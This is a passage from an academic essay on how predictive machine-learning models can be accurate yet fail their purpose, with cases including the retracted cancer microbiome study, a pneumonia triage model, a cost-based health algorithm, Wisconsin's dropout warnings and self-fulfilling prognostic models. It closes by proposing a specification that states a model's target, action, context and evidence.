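A developer might reply that economists already accept the survey, so a model that predicts it well is as good a measure. This is a fair defence if the survey is valid for the places and decisions in question, and if the model's errors do not fall mainly on the poor. But somebody has to show that these conditions hold, and a developer who is only predicting can leave that to others. Mussgnug proposes that we interpret some models as measurements, which would make the developer responsible for their validity. He also argues, in *AI Operationalism*, that the habit of equating poverty with one measure of it is not mere naivety.

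So Ratti and Zuchowski are right that the effect fits badly with the field's norms, which require an argument for validity. But they have identified only a missing argument, and a particular model may turn out to measure poverty quite well once somebody supplies that argument.

### Microbes in tumours

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that almost every type of cancer has a characteristic mixture of microbes. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours and normal tissue. Sequencing machines produce this data in short fragments called *reads*. Poore and colleagues took the reads that had not matched the human genome, compared them with a database of microbes, and counted the matches for each genus. Models trained on these counts distinguished 32 of 33 cancer types from the rest, mostly with an accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent.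 Some models used only traces of microbial DNA in the blood, which suggested a new way to diagnose cancer.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes that made no sense in human disease. Some live in the ocean or in extreme environments, and nobody had ever reported them in people. The researchers reanalysed the data and found two major errors.

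The first was that many of the "microbial" reads were human. Matching reads to the human genome is imperfect, and it had left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample, depending on the type of cancer. The database contained thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which included stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. A leftover human read could therefore match a "bacterial" genome, and the database had no human genome for it to match instead.

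In the bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus*, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36 in their reanalysis. To confirm the cause, they compared one tumour's reads with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes and got 1,434,287 matches, of which 98.1 per cent also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792. Of the bladder cancer counts of 10 or more, 98.5 per cent were at least ten times too high.

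The second error occurred when Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples. The adjustment somehow gave samples values that depended on their type of cancer. For example, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples contained no reads from the virus *Hepandensovirus*, and the remaining one contained two. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value this low. A model could therefore recognise the cancer from values that the adjustment had created.

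Gihawi and colleagues then tested how accurate this error alone could make the models. They selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 genera for which every original count was zero, so the counts contained no information about cancer. They replaced these counts with the adjusted values and ran the original code. Half of the resulting models identified at least 94 per cent of the samples of their cancer type, and 14 of the 32 models performed as well as the originals or better.

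*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that the paper has since been retracted. It examined 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and again found that many of the published counts were more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had used those counts. Poore's team defended the retracted paper's conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing in part that a study of different patients had confirmed them. Tumours may have characteristic microbes, but that would not validate the original models, which could perform just as well if tumours had none.

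Ratti and Zuchowski treat the implausible microbes as a misalignment between the models' effect and what cancer researchers know, though they also blame the input data. The test from the previous section suggests that the data were at fault. If the models had found real microbes characteristic of each cancer, their output would have helped to explain the disease and perhaps to diagnose it. The purpose was therefore sound, but the outputs were wrong, which makes the implausible microbes a symptom of a malfunction.

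The models told cancers apart by the numbers they were given, as their developers had trained them to do, but the adjustment had already added information about the type of cancer to those numbers. A doctor does not know a new patient's type of cancer in advance, so the adjustment could not add that information to the new patient's numbers.

### When a discovery contradicts the field

If we reject every model that conflicts with established knowledge, we may also reject real discoveries. Microbes in tumours are an example. According to *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals*, scientists considered them a "mirage" as late as 2015, before researchers found bacteria in more than three quarters of pancreatic cancers. More recently, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found that many reported links between microbes and tumours are probably false.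 But it also found that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread in the laboratory.

A field's established theories can also support a purpose that should be rejected. In the nineteenth century Cesare Lombroso, who founded the Positivist School of criminology, taught that some people are born criminals and can be identified by measuring their faces. A classifier like Wu and Zhang's would have fitted his theory, and so would have met Durán's demand for a connection with theories of crime. Bowyer and colleagues note that Lombroso's work lost its standing because he had not used valid control groups. Wu and Zhang's photographs have much the same defect. A field's methods for checking claims therefore seem a safer guide than its current conclusions.

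Durán has a good reply to the worry about discovery. BenevolentAI, a system that drew on a great deal of medical knowledge, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that finds the drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers should not take this version's suggestion at face value, but could come to believe it after relating the drug to what they knew about the disease and testing it in clinical trials. On this view, a conflict with established knowledge is a reason to test a result before relying on it. Gihawi and colleagues did this. They write that the implausible microbes were "not a fatal flaw" on their own, but they checked the data because of them.

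The more implausible a result is, the more testing it needs. One study that used Poore's data predicted survival in breast cancer partly from *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in very hot water at deep-sea vents. Suppose the odds that it lives in breast tumours are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that an accurate model is certain to result if it does, and that an error in the data has a 5 per cent chance of producing one if it does not. The model's success then multiplies the odds by 1/0.05, or 20, raising them to only 1 to 50. Higher accuracy would hardly help, because errors in the data can produce perfect accuracy too. But if another laboratory then found the microbe in fresh tumours by a different method, and an error would produce that finding only once in 1,000 times, the odds would rise to 20 to 1 in favour.

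Bowyer and colleagues are convinced that no algorithm can detect criminality from faces, but they describe what would be a more convincing experiment. Researchers could use pairs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photograph, and withhold the test images from the developers. The photographs should date from before any arrest, since prison can change a face. A classifier that passed would deserve further study, though it would have predicted criminal records rather than criminality.

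Evidence of this kind does not overturn norms. Even if the classifier passed every test, it would still be wrong to detain a man for his face, because the principle that people should be held responsible for what they have done is not a prediction that photographs could refute. Ratti and Zuchowski mention knowledge and norms together, but developers have to respond to them differently. They can look for better evidence when a purpose conflicts with what a field knows, but if it conflicts with a norm, they have to change the purpose or persuade people that the norm is mistaken.

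## Accurate predictions that do not serve the purpose

Ratti and Zuchowski's third kind of failure covers models that have an unobjectionable purpose and fairly accurate outputs but still do not help. Their example, the model for pneumonia patients, rated those with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. An accurate model can also fail because its label is a proxy for something else, because its users need something other than a prediction, or because acting on the prediction changes the outcome. These faults need different fixes, and making the model more accurate would not remove any of them.

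### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. The aim was to reduce costs without worsening outcomes. Admitting everybody was not a safe alternative, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

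*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic of a patient a weight and adds up the results. The researchers also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients.

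The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2017), adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Since the rule-based method had found the pattern, the neural networks almost certainly had too. A hospital that followed their predictions might have sent people with asthma home without the care that had kept their risk low.

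The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

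Whether this is a misalignment or a malfunction depends on how we describe the effect function. Ratti and Zuchowski describe it as classifying patients as high or low risk, which leaves open what treatment the risk assumes. If the developers wanted to predict who would die under existing care, this looks like a misalignment, because even a perfect prediction would have rated people with asthma as low-risk. If they wanted to predict who would die *when treated as outpatients*, the low scores were wrong and the model malfunctioned. The label, whether the patient died, would then differ from the target most for the patients who had received the most care.

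The same predictions can suit another user. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers a later model that also predicts a lower risk for people with asthma. He calls it correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide treatment. An insurer forecasting deaths needs to know the risk under the care its customers will actually get, so the low figure for people with asthma is the right one.

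### An interpretable model or a better record

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as a neural network and that people could also inspect. They went back to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 characteristics for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. In the model, the probability of death *p* satisfies

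ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. Each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> maps a single characteristic, such as age, to an amount that raises or lowers the risk, and researchers can draw it as a curve. Each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> does the same for a pair of characteristics. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, whose results are hard to inspect. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the new model lost little or no accuracy.

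It also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term for asthma or having an expert redraw it. About 10.9 per cent of patients died, which corresponds to log odds of −2.1. In an invented example, asthma contributes −0.3, so an otherwise average patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 8.3 per cent. Deleting the term raises the prediction to 10.9 per cent. If the patient's risk at home would really be 25 per cent, the term should be about +1.0, but an expert could not estimate this number from the data, because hospitals admitted nearly everybody with asthma. Deleting the term may not remove the pattern, because a model retrained without it might use wheezing, which the data also record.

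Ratti and Zuchowski think that Caruana and colleagues drew the wrong lesson. They argue that the developers should have realised that the model was unsuitable for triage, because it did not account for the extensive treatment that people with asthma receive. They quote London, who says that triage allocates resources against a "baseline risk of death that is independent of current medical practice". Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the developers could have seen that the classifications were unsuitable if they had documented that the data reflected aggressive treatment in intensive care.

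They are right about the cause. The rules, the logistic regression and the 2015 model were all interpretable, but all three still learned from their labels that asthma lowers the risk.

But a readable rule exposed the pattern. Developers can record that people with asthma received unusual care only if somebody has noticed it, and Caruana doubts that anybody can notice everything, because data are "much too difficult to fully understand". Later work on the dataset supports him. The 2015 model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, two patterns that the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

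Ratti and Zuchowski could reply that the most important entry, "The label records deaths under the care that patients received", is true of almost any hospital's data, so developers can write it down before they train a model. They can then ask doctors which patients get unusual care. An emergency doctor might well have mentioned asthma at once, though she would be less likely to list every such condition or to know how much each one distorts the predictions. An interpretable model can supply candidate conditions for her to check, so the two remedies work better together.

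London's baseline risk is also hard to obtain. Hospital records describe people who received some kind of care, and it would be unethical to send people with asthma home to find out how many die. A doctor also could not decide whom to admit from the baseline alone, because she needs to know how much admission would reduce each patient's risk. The hospital with 100 places in its support programme needed the same kind of information.

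### Health costs in place of health needs

Extra care made some of the pneumonia patients look healthier than they were. When the label is the money spent on a patient, too little care can have the same effect.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial product that American health systems used to identify patients with complex health needs for additional help. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. Most of these products are proprietary, so outsiders can usually only guess why they err, but the researchers had the data to trace this product's errors to their source.

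The product predicted what each patient's health care would cost. Sick people generally cost more to treat, and by some measures of accuracy cost looked like a good stand-in for health. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients because access to care is unequal. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

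A simplified equation shows how such a gap arises. Let *N* be what it would cost to treat everything that is wrong with a patient, and *a* the fraction of this that the patient actually gets. The recorded cost is

*C* = *aN*.

Suppose the programme accepts everybody with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A patient who gets all the care she needs qualifies when *N* reaches $8,000. One who gets only 60 per cent of it qualifies when *N* reaches about $13,300, so she must need two thirds more care to get the same score. A perfect prediction of *C* reproduces this gap. Removing race from the inputs would not close it, because the bias is in the label.

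Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that treatment costs less, by definition, when people cannot get it. They recommend that developers draw a diagram of what causes what. Here, arrows would run from need and access to care to cost, and from ethnicity to access. If the data do not include access, developers should state how it might affect the predictions. Developers cannot derive the diagram from the data alone, because several diagrams could fit the same data, so they also need experiments or people who know how patients obtain care.

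Social scientists would call this fault a lack of *construct validity*, which is also at issue in surveys of poverty. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or intelligence, so researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) apply this idea to predictive models by asking whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

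One way to check construct validity is to see whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Cost roughly does, since sick people usually have larger bills. Another way is to see whether the measure varies with things it should not depend on. Cost fails this check because it varies with access to care among people who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect ran this second check when they compared patients who had the same score. An ordinary test of the model would not have revealed the fault, because it compares predicted costs with actual costs.

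Unlike the developers of the poverty models, these researchers could compare the label with other evidence, in this case signs of illness. That evidence also suggests repairing the model by training it to predict illness instead of cost. The new label would need checking too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as smaller bills. A model trained to predict diagnoses could therefore repeat part of the error.

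Cost would have been the right label for a finance department that wants to forecast next year's spending, because the department needs to predict *C*, including the effects of unequal access. The same prediction becomes misaligned when somebody uses it to decide who needs help.

### Warnings with no plan attached

Sometimes the label is close to what people care about, but they need something other than a prediction. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 characteristics of each pupil in grades 6 to 9 (mostly aged 11 to 15) to give schools a risk score for that pupil. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) describes how the system selected the best of many candidate models and averaged them.

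The department said that the predictions "can lead to critical interventions" that stop pupils from dropping out. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on how they responded.

In the terms of Houkes and Vermaas, the department supplied an artefact without a use plan. It left each school to work out how to use a high risk score to help a pupil graduate. The score does not help a headteacher decide whether to offer tutoring to a pupil at high risk of dropping out, call the parents or do nothing.

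How useful a prediction is depends on what people can do with it and what they already know. Suppose a school can tutor ten pupils, and that one in five pupils who would otherwise drop out will stay in school if tutored.

| Who chooses the ten pupils | Future dropouts among them | Success of tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 7 | 20% | 1.4 |
| A good model | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
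| A perfect model | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Teachers, with better tutoring | 7 | 40% | 2.8 |

Even a perfect model would help this school less than better tutoring would. If the school had no tutors, every figure in the last column would be zero. The numbers are invented. A school whose teachers knew little about their pupils would gain much more from a model.

A prediction's effect also depends on the people who make the final decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building particular social preferences into predictions could backfire, because decision-makers who do not share those preferences might ignore the predictions.

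Other early warning systems seem to have helped. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. This is evidence against dismissing such systems in general, though attending lessons and passing courses are more immediate goals than graduating. A school can also issue warnings without machine learning, by setting an alert for any pupil whose average grade falls below a certain level. But a learned model may find patterns that school leaders have missed. Districts can also pool their data to train a model, which helps small districts with too few past pupils to train their own.

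Wisconsin's scores could also have served their purpose if schools had known how to act on them and had the means to do so. Giving schools a plan and funding it would fix this without changing the model.

The results are also hard to interpret without a record of what schools did. If a pupil with a high score graduates, the prediction may have been a false alarm, or a teacher may have acted on it and helped the pupil graduate.

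### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A good prediction can look wrong if an intervention succeeds, or right if the intervention causes harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when each happens in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for those who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond *better* to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the people it helped and still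 gives it to people it does not help.

We can put invented numbers on this, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everybody gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Because this model has only two possible outputs, one for each kind of tumour, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors to whom it gave the better prognosis and the share of non-survivors to whom it gave the worse one. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, they were 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC was about 0.71. The model therefore appears to have improved, even though 20 more patients died.

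Conversely, a beneficial model's AUC can fall once a hospital acts on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If nobody is treated, a model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. If the hospital treats the high-risk patients and their heart attacks fall from 40 to 20, the AUC drops to 0.60 because the groups' outcomes have become more alike. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy policy and might abandon the treatment policy that prevented 20 heart attacks.

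In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, we can tell whether a change in the AUC is a good sign if we know which patients got the treatment before the new policy, which get it under the new policy, and whether the AUC rose or fell.

| New policy | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients at high risk | Nobody got treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |
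| Treat the patients at high risk | Everybody got treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those with a good prognosis | Nobody got treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those with a good prognosis | Everybody got treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the heart attack example in the first. The table omits the model's accuracy on the original data because that accuracy does not affect the answer.

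Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a probability of 40 per cent, 40 per cent have the outcome. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has either left everybody's treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A buyer who insists that a model stay calibrated in use is therefore, in this setting, asking for one that does not affect patients' outcomes. Losing calibration does not show that a model has helped patients either. In both examples above, the model gives one group a probability of 40 per cent and the true figure becomes 20 per cent, in one case because more patients died and in the other because fewer had heart attacks.

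The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so a manager cannot look up the answer in the table. But the general warning does not depend on these assumptions. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also describe a real practice with the same structure. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that treatment would be futile. This practice may be safe, but the accuracy of the scores is not enough to establish that.

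Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance on monitoring from the American and European medicines regulators and found that it concentrated on predictive performance. They would prefer hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. For developers who want to improve treatment decisions, they recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment, or the difference between those outcomes.

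If a hospital had relied on the pneumonia networks and sent people with asthma home, more of them would presumably have died than the networks predicted. Somebody might then have noticed the drop in accuracy, although only after the deaths. In the radiotherapy example, the patients who lose their treatment die as predicted, so there is no drop in accuracy to notice.

### Against the whole class

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues question the legitimacy of the whole class of decision-making algorithms built to maximise predictive accuracy. In their view, faults like these are typical of the class, so critics should not have to rediscover them in each new system.

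The developers of the cost model could have halved its error without identifying any more of the sick patients whom the health system had neglected. In each of the four cases, the fault lies in a step that accuracy does not measure, however high it is: from the label to the target, from the prediction to an action, or from the action to its result.

But the class also includes systems that seem to serve their purpose. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) cites Wang and colleagues alongside research on preventing childhood lead poisoning. Suppose a city predicts in which homes a child will get lead poisoning, and inspectors remove the lead paint before this happens. Removing the paint eliminates almost all of the risk, so visits do the most good in the homes at highest risk. The label, lead in a child's blood, is close to the harm itself, and the inspectors know what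 to do with the prediction. The city would still have to check whether some children never get a blood test, but this is a much smaller problem than using bills to measure illness. Kleinberg and colleagues' model for hip and knee replacements is another fairly good candidate.

Refusing to use a model also leaves the decision to a person, who makes her own predictions. The teachers in the example above chose fewer future dropouts than the model did. A health system without an algorithm might pick patients for extra help by looking at last year's bills, and make the same mistake. A fair comparison is between the model and what people would do without it. Still, it seems reasonable to demand more from a model than from one administrator, because a widely used model repeats its mistake in many places.

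A defender of these systems could also say that developers can repair the faults. They can predict illness instead of cost, and a school authority can add a plan to its warnings. But a defender who says this concedes that predictive accuracy is not always the right goal. To repair the radiotherapy model, developers would estimate how much the treatment helps each patient, and they would then no longer simply be maximising the accuracy with which they predict who survives.

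The objection to the whole class therefore works best as a presumption that developers can overcome by showing, for their own system, that the label matches the target, that somebody can act on the output, and that acting on it helps. A city could support its case for the lead programme with blood tests and inspection records. Wisconsin issued its warnings for over a decade without collecting the evidence it would have needed to make such a case.

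## Stating what a model is for

Developers have to write down a model's target, the action somebody should take on its output and how that action should help before they can show that the model's label matches the target, that somebody can act on the output and that acting on it helps. A description such as "detects skin cancer to support doctors" is not enough, because it does not separate the effect from the purpose and leaves out the steps that are supposed to connect them.

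### A specification with eight fields

In the skin-cancer example that Ratti and Zuchowski take from the SPIRIT-AI guideline, users remove a lesion at a probability of, say, 80 per cent. The example gives the output and one action, but not who reads the percentage, what happens to a patient at 79 per cent, or what the hospital hopes to achieve.

A fuller specification for the hospital's model for moles might look like this. The entries are invented.

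| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and label | Target: whether the mole is malignant. Label: a pathologist's finding on the removed tissue |
| Output | A calibrated probability that the mole is malignant |
| User | Doctors at the hospital's skin clinic who have learned to use its camera |
| Action taken on the output | At 80 per cent or more, remove the mole at the first visit. From 1 to 80 per cent, send the patient to a dermatologist. Below 1 per cent, send the patient home |
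| State of affairs sought | Fewer of the clinic's patients die of melanoma than now, and no more of them lose harmless moles |
| Context of use | Adults whose family doctor found a mole suspicious, in a clinic where a dermatologist is available within two weeks |
| Supporting evidence | For the effect: calibration and error rates at clinics that supplied no training images, for each skin type. For the purpose: none yet |
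| Uses excluded | Screening people who have no suspicious mole, photographs from patients' phones, decisions about insurance |

The first two fields give the model's effect function, and the fifth gives its purpose function. The user and the action make up a use plan. The evidence has two parts because a clinic could confirm all the model's accuracy figures without learning whether fewer patients die.

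Filling in one field of the specification often shows what belongs in another. Pathologists examine only removed moles, so the training data contain no moles that doctors thought harmless. The model may do badly on those, so the specification limits the context to suspicious moles and excludes screening. A developer who had written only "detects melanoma" would have had no obvious reason to exclude screening.

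The purpose has two parts because a clinic could achieve the first by removing every mole it sees. "None yet" is also a valid entry. A buyer who reads it knows that the link between the effect and the purpose is still a guess.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, proposes a similar checklist for auditors. It covers the declared purpose, the context and conditions of use, the target population, constraints on deployment, excluded uses, and whatever the system depends on in its surroundings, such as sensors or human oversight. The last item is a good addition to the context field, since the model for moles depends on the clinic's camera. But the checklist has no separate entries for the action and the state of affairs sought, so a provider could fill it in with a purpose that only repeats the effect.

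### What an 80 per cent threshold implies

Suppose for now that a doctor can only remove a mole or leave it. Let *p* be the probability that the mole is malignant, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the harm of removing a benign mole (a false positive) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the harm of leaving a malignant one (a false negative). We count the harm of a correct decision as zero. Removing the mole then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, and leaving it has an expected harm of *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Removal is better when

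(1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> < *pC*<sub>FN</sub>,

which we can rearrange to give *p* > *p*\*, where

*p*\* = *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

| Harm of a missed cancer, compared with a needless excision | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 80% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 20% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% |

A threshold of 80 per cent implies that a needless excision is four times as bad as a missed cancer. Hardly any patient would agree, since an excision leaves a small scar and a missed cancer can kill. The guideline's figure only illustrates how to state a threshold and is not medical advice, but it shows that developers can state a threshold clearly without noticing what it implies.

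There are two ways in which 80 per cent could still be reasonable. One is that the patients below the threshold do not simply go home. Suppose that a needless excision counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer as 20, and a visit to a dermatologist as 0.2. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the dermatologist is always right. The expected harms are then

- 20*p* for sending the patient home,
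- 0.2 for sending the patient to the dermatologist, and
- 1 − *p* for removing the mole at once.

The specification's thresholds are 1 and 80 per cent, because sending the patient home is best when *p* is below 1 per cent and removing the mole at once is best when *p* is above 80 per cent. In between, the patient should see the dermatologist. With only two actions, the same views about harm would have given a single threshold of 4.8 per cent, so nobody can judge the 80 per cent threshold without knowing what happens to patients below it.

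The output may instead be uncalibrated. Suppose the developers trained the model on equal numbers of malignant and benign moles, but only 5 per cent of the clinic's moles are malignant. If malignant moles look the same in the clinic as in the training data, and benign ones do too, the odds of malignancy in the clinic are one nineteenth of those implied by the model's output. An output of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, then corresponds to actual odds of 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. A doctor who removes moles once the output reaches 80 per cent is therefore treating a missed cancer as almost five times as bad as a needless excision.

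The invented model that classified 1,000 new moles earlier is not calibrated. Only 67 per cent of the moles it scored above 0.8 were malignant, whereas with a calibrated model at least 80 per cent would have been. The formula for *p*\* therefore doesn't apply to its outputs, but the hospital can still choose between thresholds by counting errors. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds seven more cancers but leads to 80 more needless operations, so the lower threshold is better if a missed cancer is more than 80/7, or about 11, times as bad as a needless operation.

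The people who decide what the model is for have to set that ratio, preferably after asking patients, because the model cannot supply it. The ratio may differ between a mole on the back and one on the face. A hospital that acts at a fixed threshold is already using such a ratio, though some doctors will dislike putting a number on it. Writing the ratio down lets people object to it.

### Choosing measures of performance

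The choice of performance measures also depends on the model's purpose. Ratti and Zuchowski report that Ratti and Graves (2022) recommend specificity for diagnosis and precision for searching patient records. Ratti and Graves pair specificity with *sensitivity*, the share of malignant moles that the model classifies as malignant, and precision with *recall*. Recall is another name for sensitivity, so the choice is between specificity and precision.

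Precision depends on how common the condition is. If a model has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a share π of the cases are positive, then

precision = *s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)].

Here are two invented models with the same sensitivity and the same specificity.

| | Searching patient records | Classifying moles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| True positives available to find | 100 | 100 |
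| Found (sensitivity 90%) | 90 | 90 |
| False positives (specificity 99%) | 999 | 19 |
| Precision | 8% | 83% |

The specificity is 99 per cent in both cases, but only the precision shows that the clerk who searches the records has to read about 12 entries for every one that mentions the disease.

This supports the advice about records, but the division between diagnosis and searching is too coarse. A model that screens the public for a disease affecting one person in a thousand is diagnostic, yet it faces the same imbalance as the model that searches the records. What the user does with a positive result matters more. If every positive result leads to an operation, the hospital needs to know what share of the operations are needless, which it can work out from the model's precision.

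The advantage of specificity is that it need not change with how common the condition is. A new hospital can put its own π into the formula to work out what precision to expect. Developers would therefore do well to report sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive cases together.

### What the medical guidelines request

Medical researchers already have guidelines for reporting much of this. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers protocols for clinical trials involving AI, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers reports of those trials, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of prediction models. Ratti and Zuchowski base the learning ensemble on these three guidelines, and many of the items they cite correspond to fields in the specification.

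For the output and the action, TRIPOD+AI calls for clear outcomes and instructions on how to interpret them. SPIRIT-AI goes further and requires researchers to explain how the output will contribute to particular decisions.

SPIRIT-AI and TRIPOD+AI also cover the user. SPIRIT-AI's reason is that, if instructions are unclear, nobody can tell afterwards whether an error came from the system or from a person who departed from the procedure. Distinguishing a malfunction from a failure to follow the use plan therefore requires a written plan.

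For the context, SPIRIT-AI requires a statement of the minimum quality of the input data and of any processing by the equipment's manufacturer. A clinic whose cameras sharpen every photograph may need to know whether the training images came from similar cameras. For the evidence, TRIPOD+AI calls for details of where the training data came from and how representative they are. TRIPOD+AI and CONSORT-AI also call for results in important subgroups. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a study in which models built from three radiology datasets performed poorly on patients from underserved populations, a problem that an average over all patients can hide.

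They find that the guidelines contain too little about the uncertainty of individual outputs and omit tools for explaining outputs. Such tools can expose shortcuts.

A more basic limit is that these are guidelines for reporting. A study that declares a threshold of 80 per cent for excision has met the request for a threshold, even if nobody would defend the number. The specification therefore needs to state the threshold along with the alternative actions and the harms used to set it.

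### Informing a decision or driving it

According to Ratti and Zuchowski, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stressed in 2019 that developers should specify how a system will contribute to health care. It distinguished systems that diagnose or *drive* clinical management from those that only *inform* it. Roughly, a doctor considers the output of an informing system along with everything else she knows, while the output of a driving system largely determines what happens next.

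The same outputs can have different results in the two roles. At a threshold of 0.8, the invented model misses 10 of 50 malignant moles. Suppose a doctor would catch 8 of those 10 if she examined them. If the model only informs her and she still examines every mole, the clinic misses two cancers. If the model drives the decision and she no longer examines moles with outputs below the threshold, the clinic misses all 10.

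Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that a model whose output overrides all further reasoning should meet stricter standards of performance. They treat the difference between informing and driving as a difference in purpose function. It seems clearer to put this difference in the action field, because the clinic wants fewer deaths from melanoma in either case.

A doctor may stop using her own judgement even when a model is labelled "inform". A low output may reassure her, so she looks less carefully and catches only four of the 10. Developers should therefore record what doctors do, for example how often they depart from the output.

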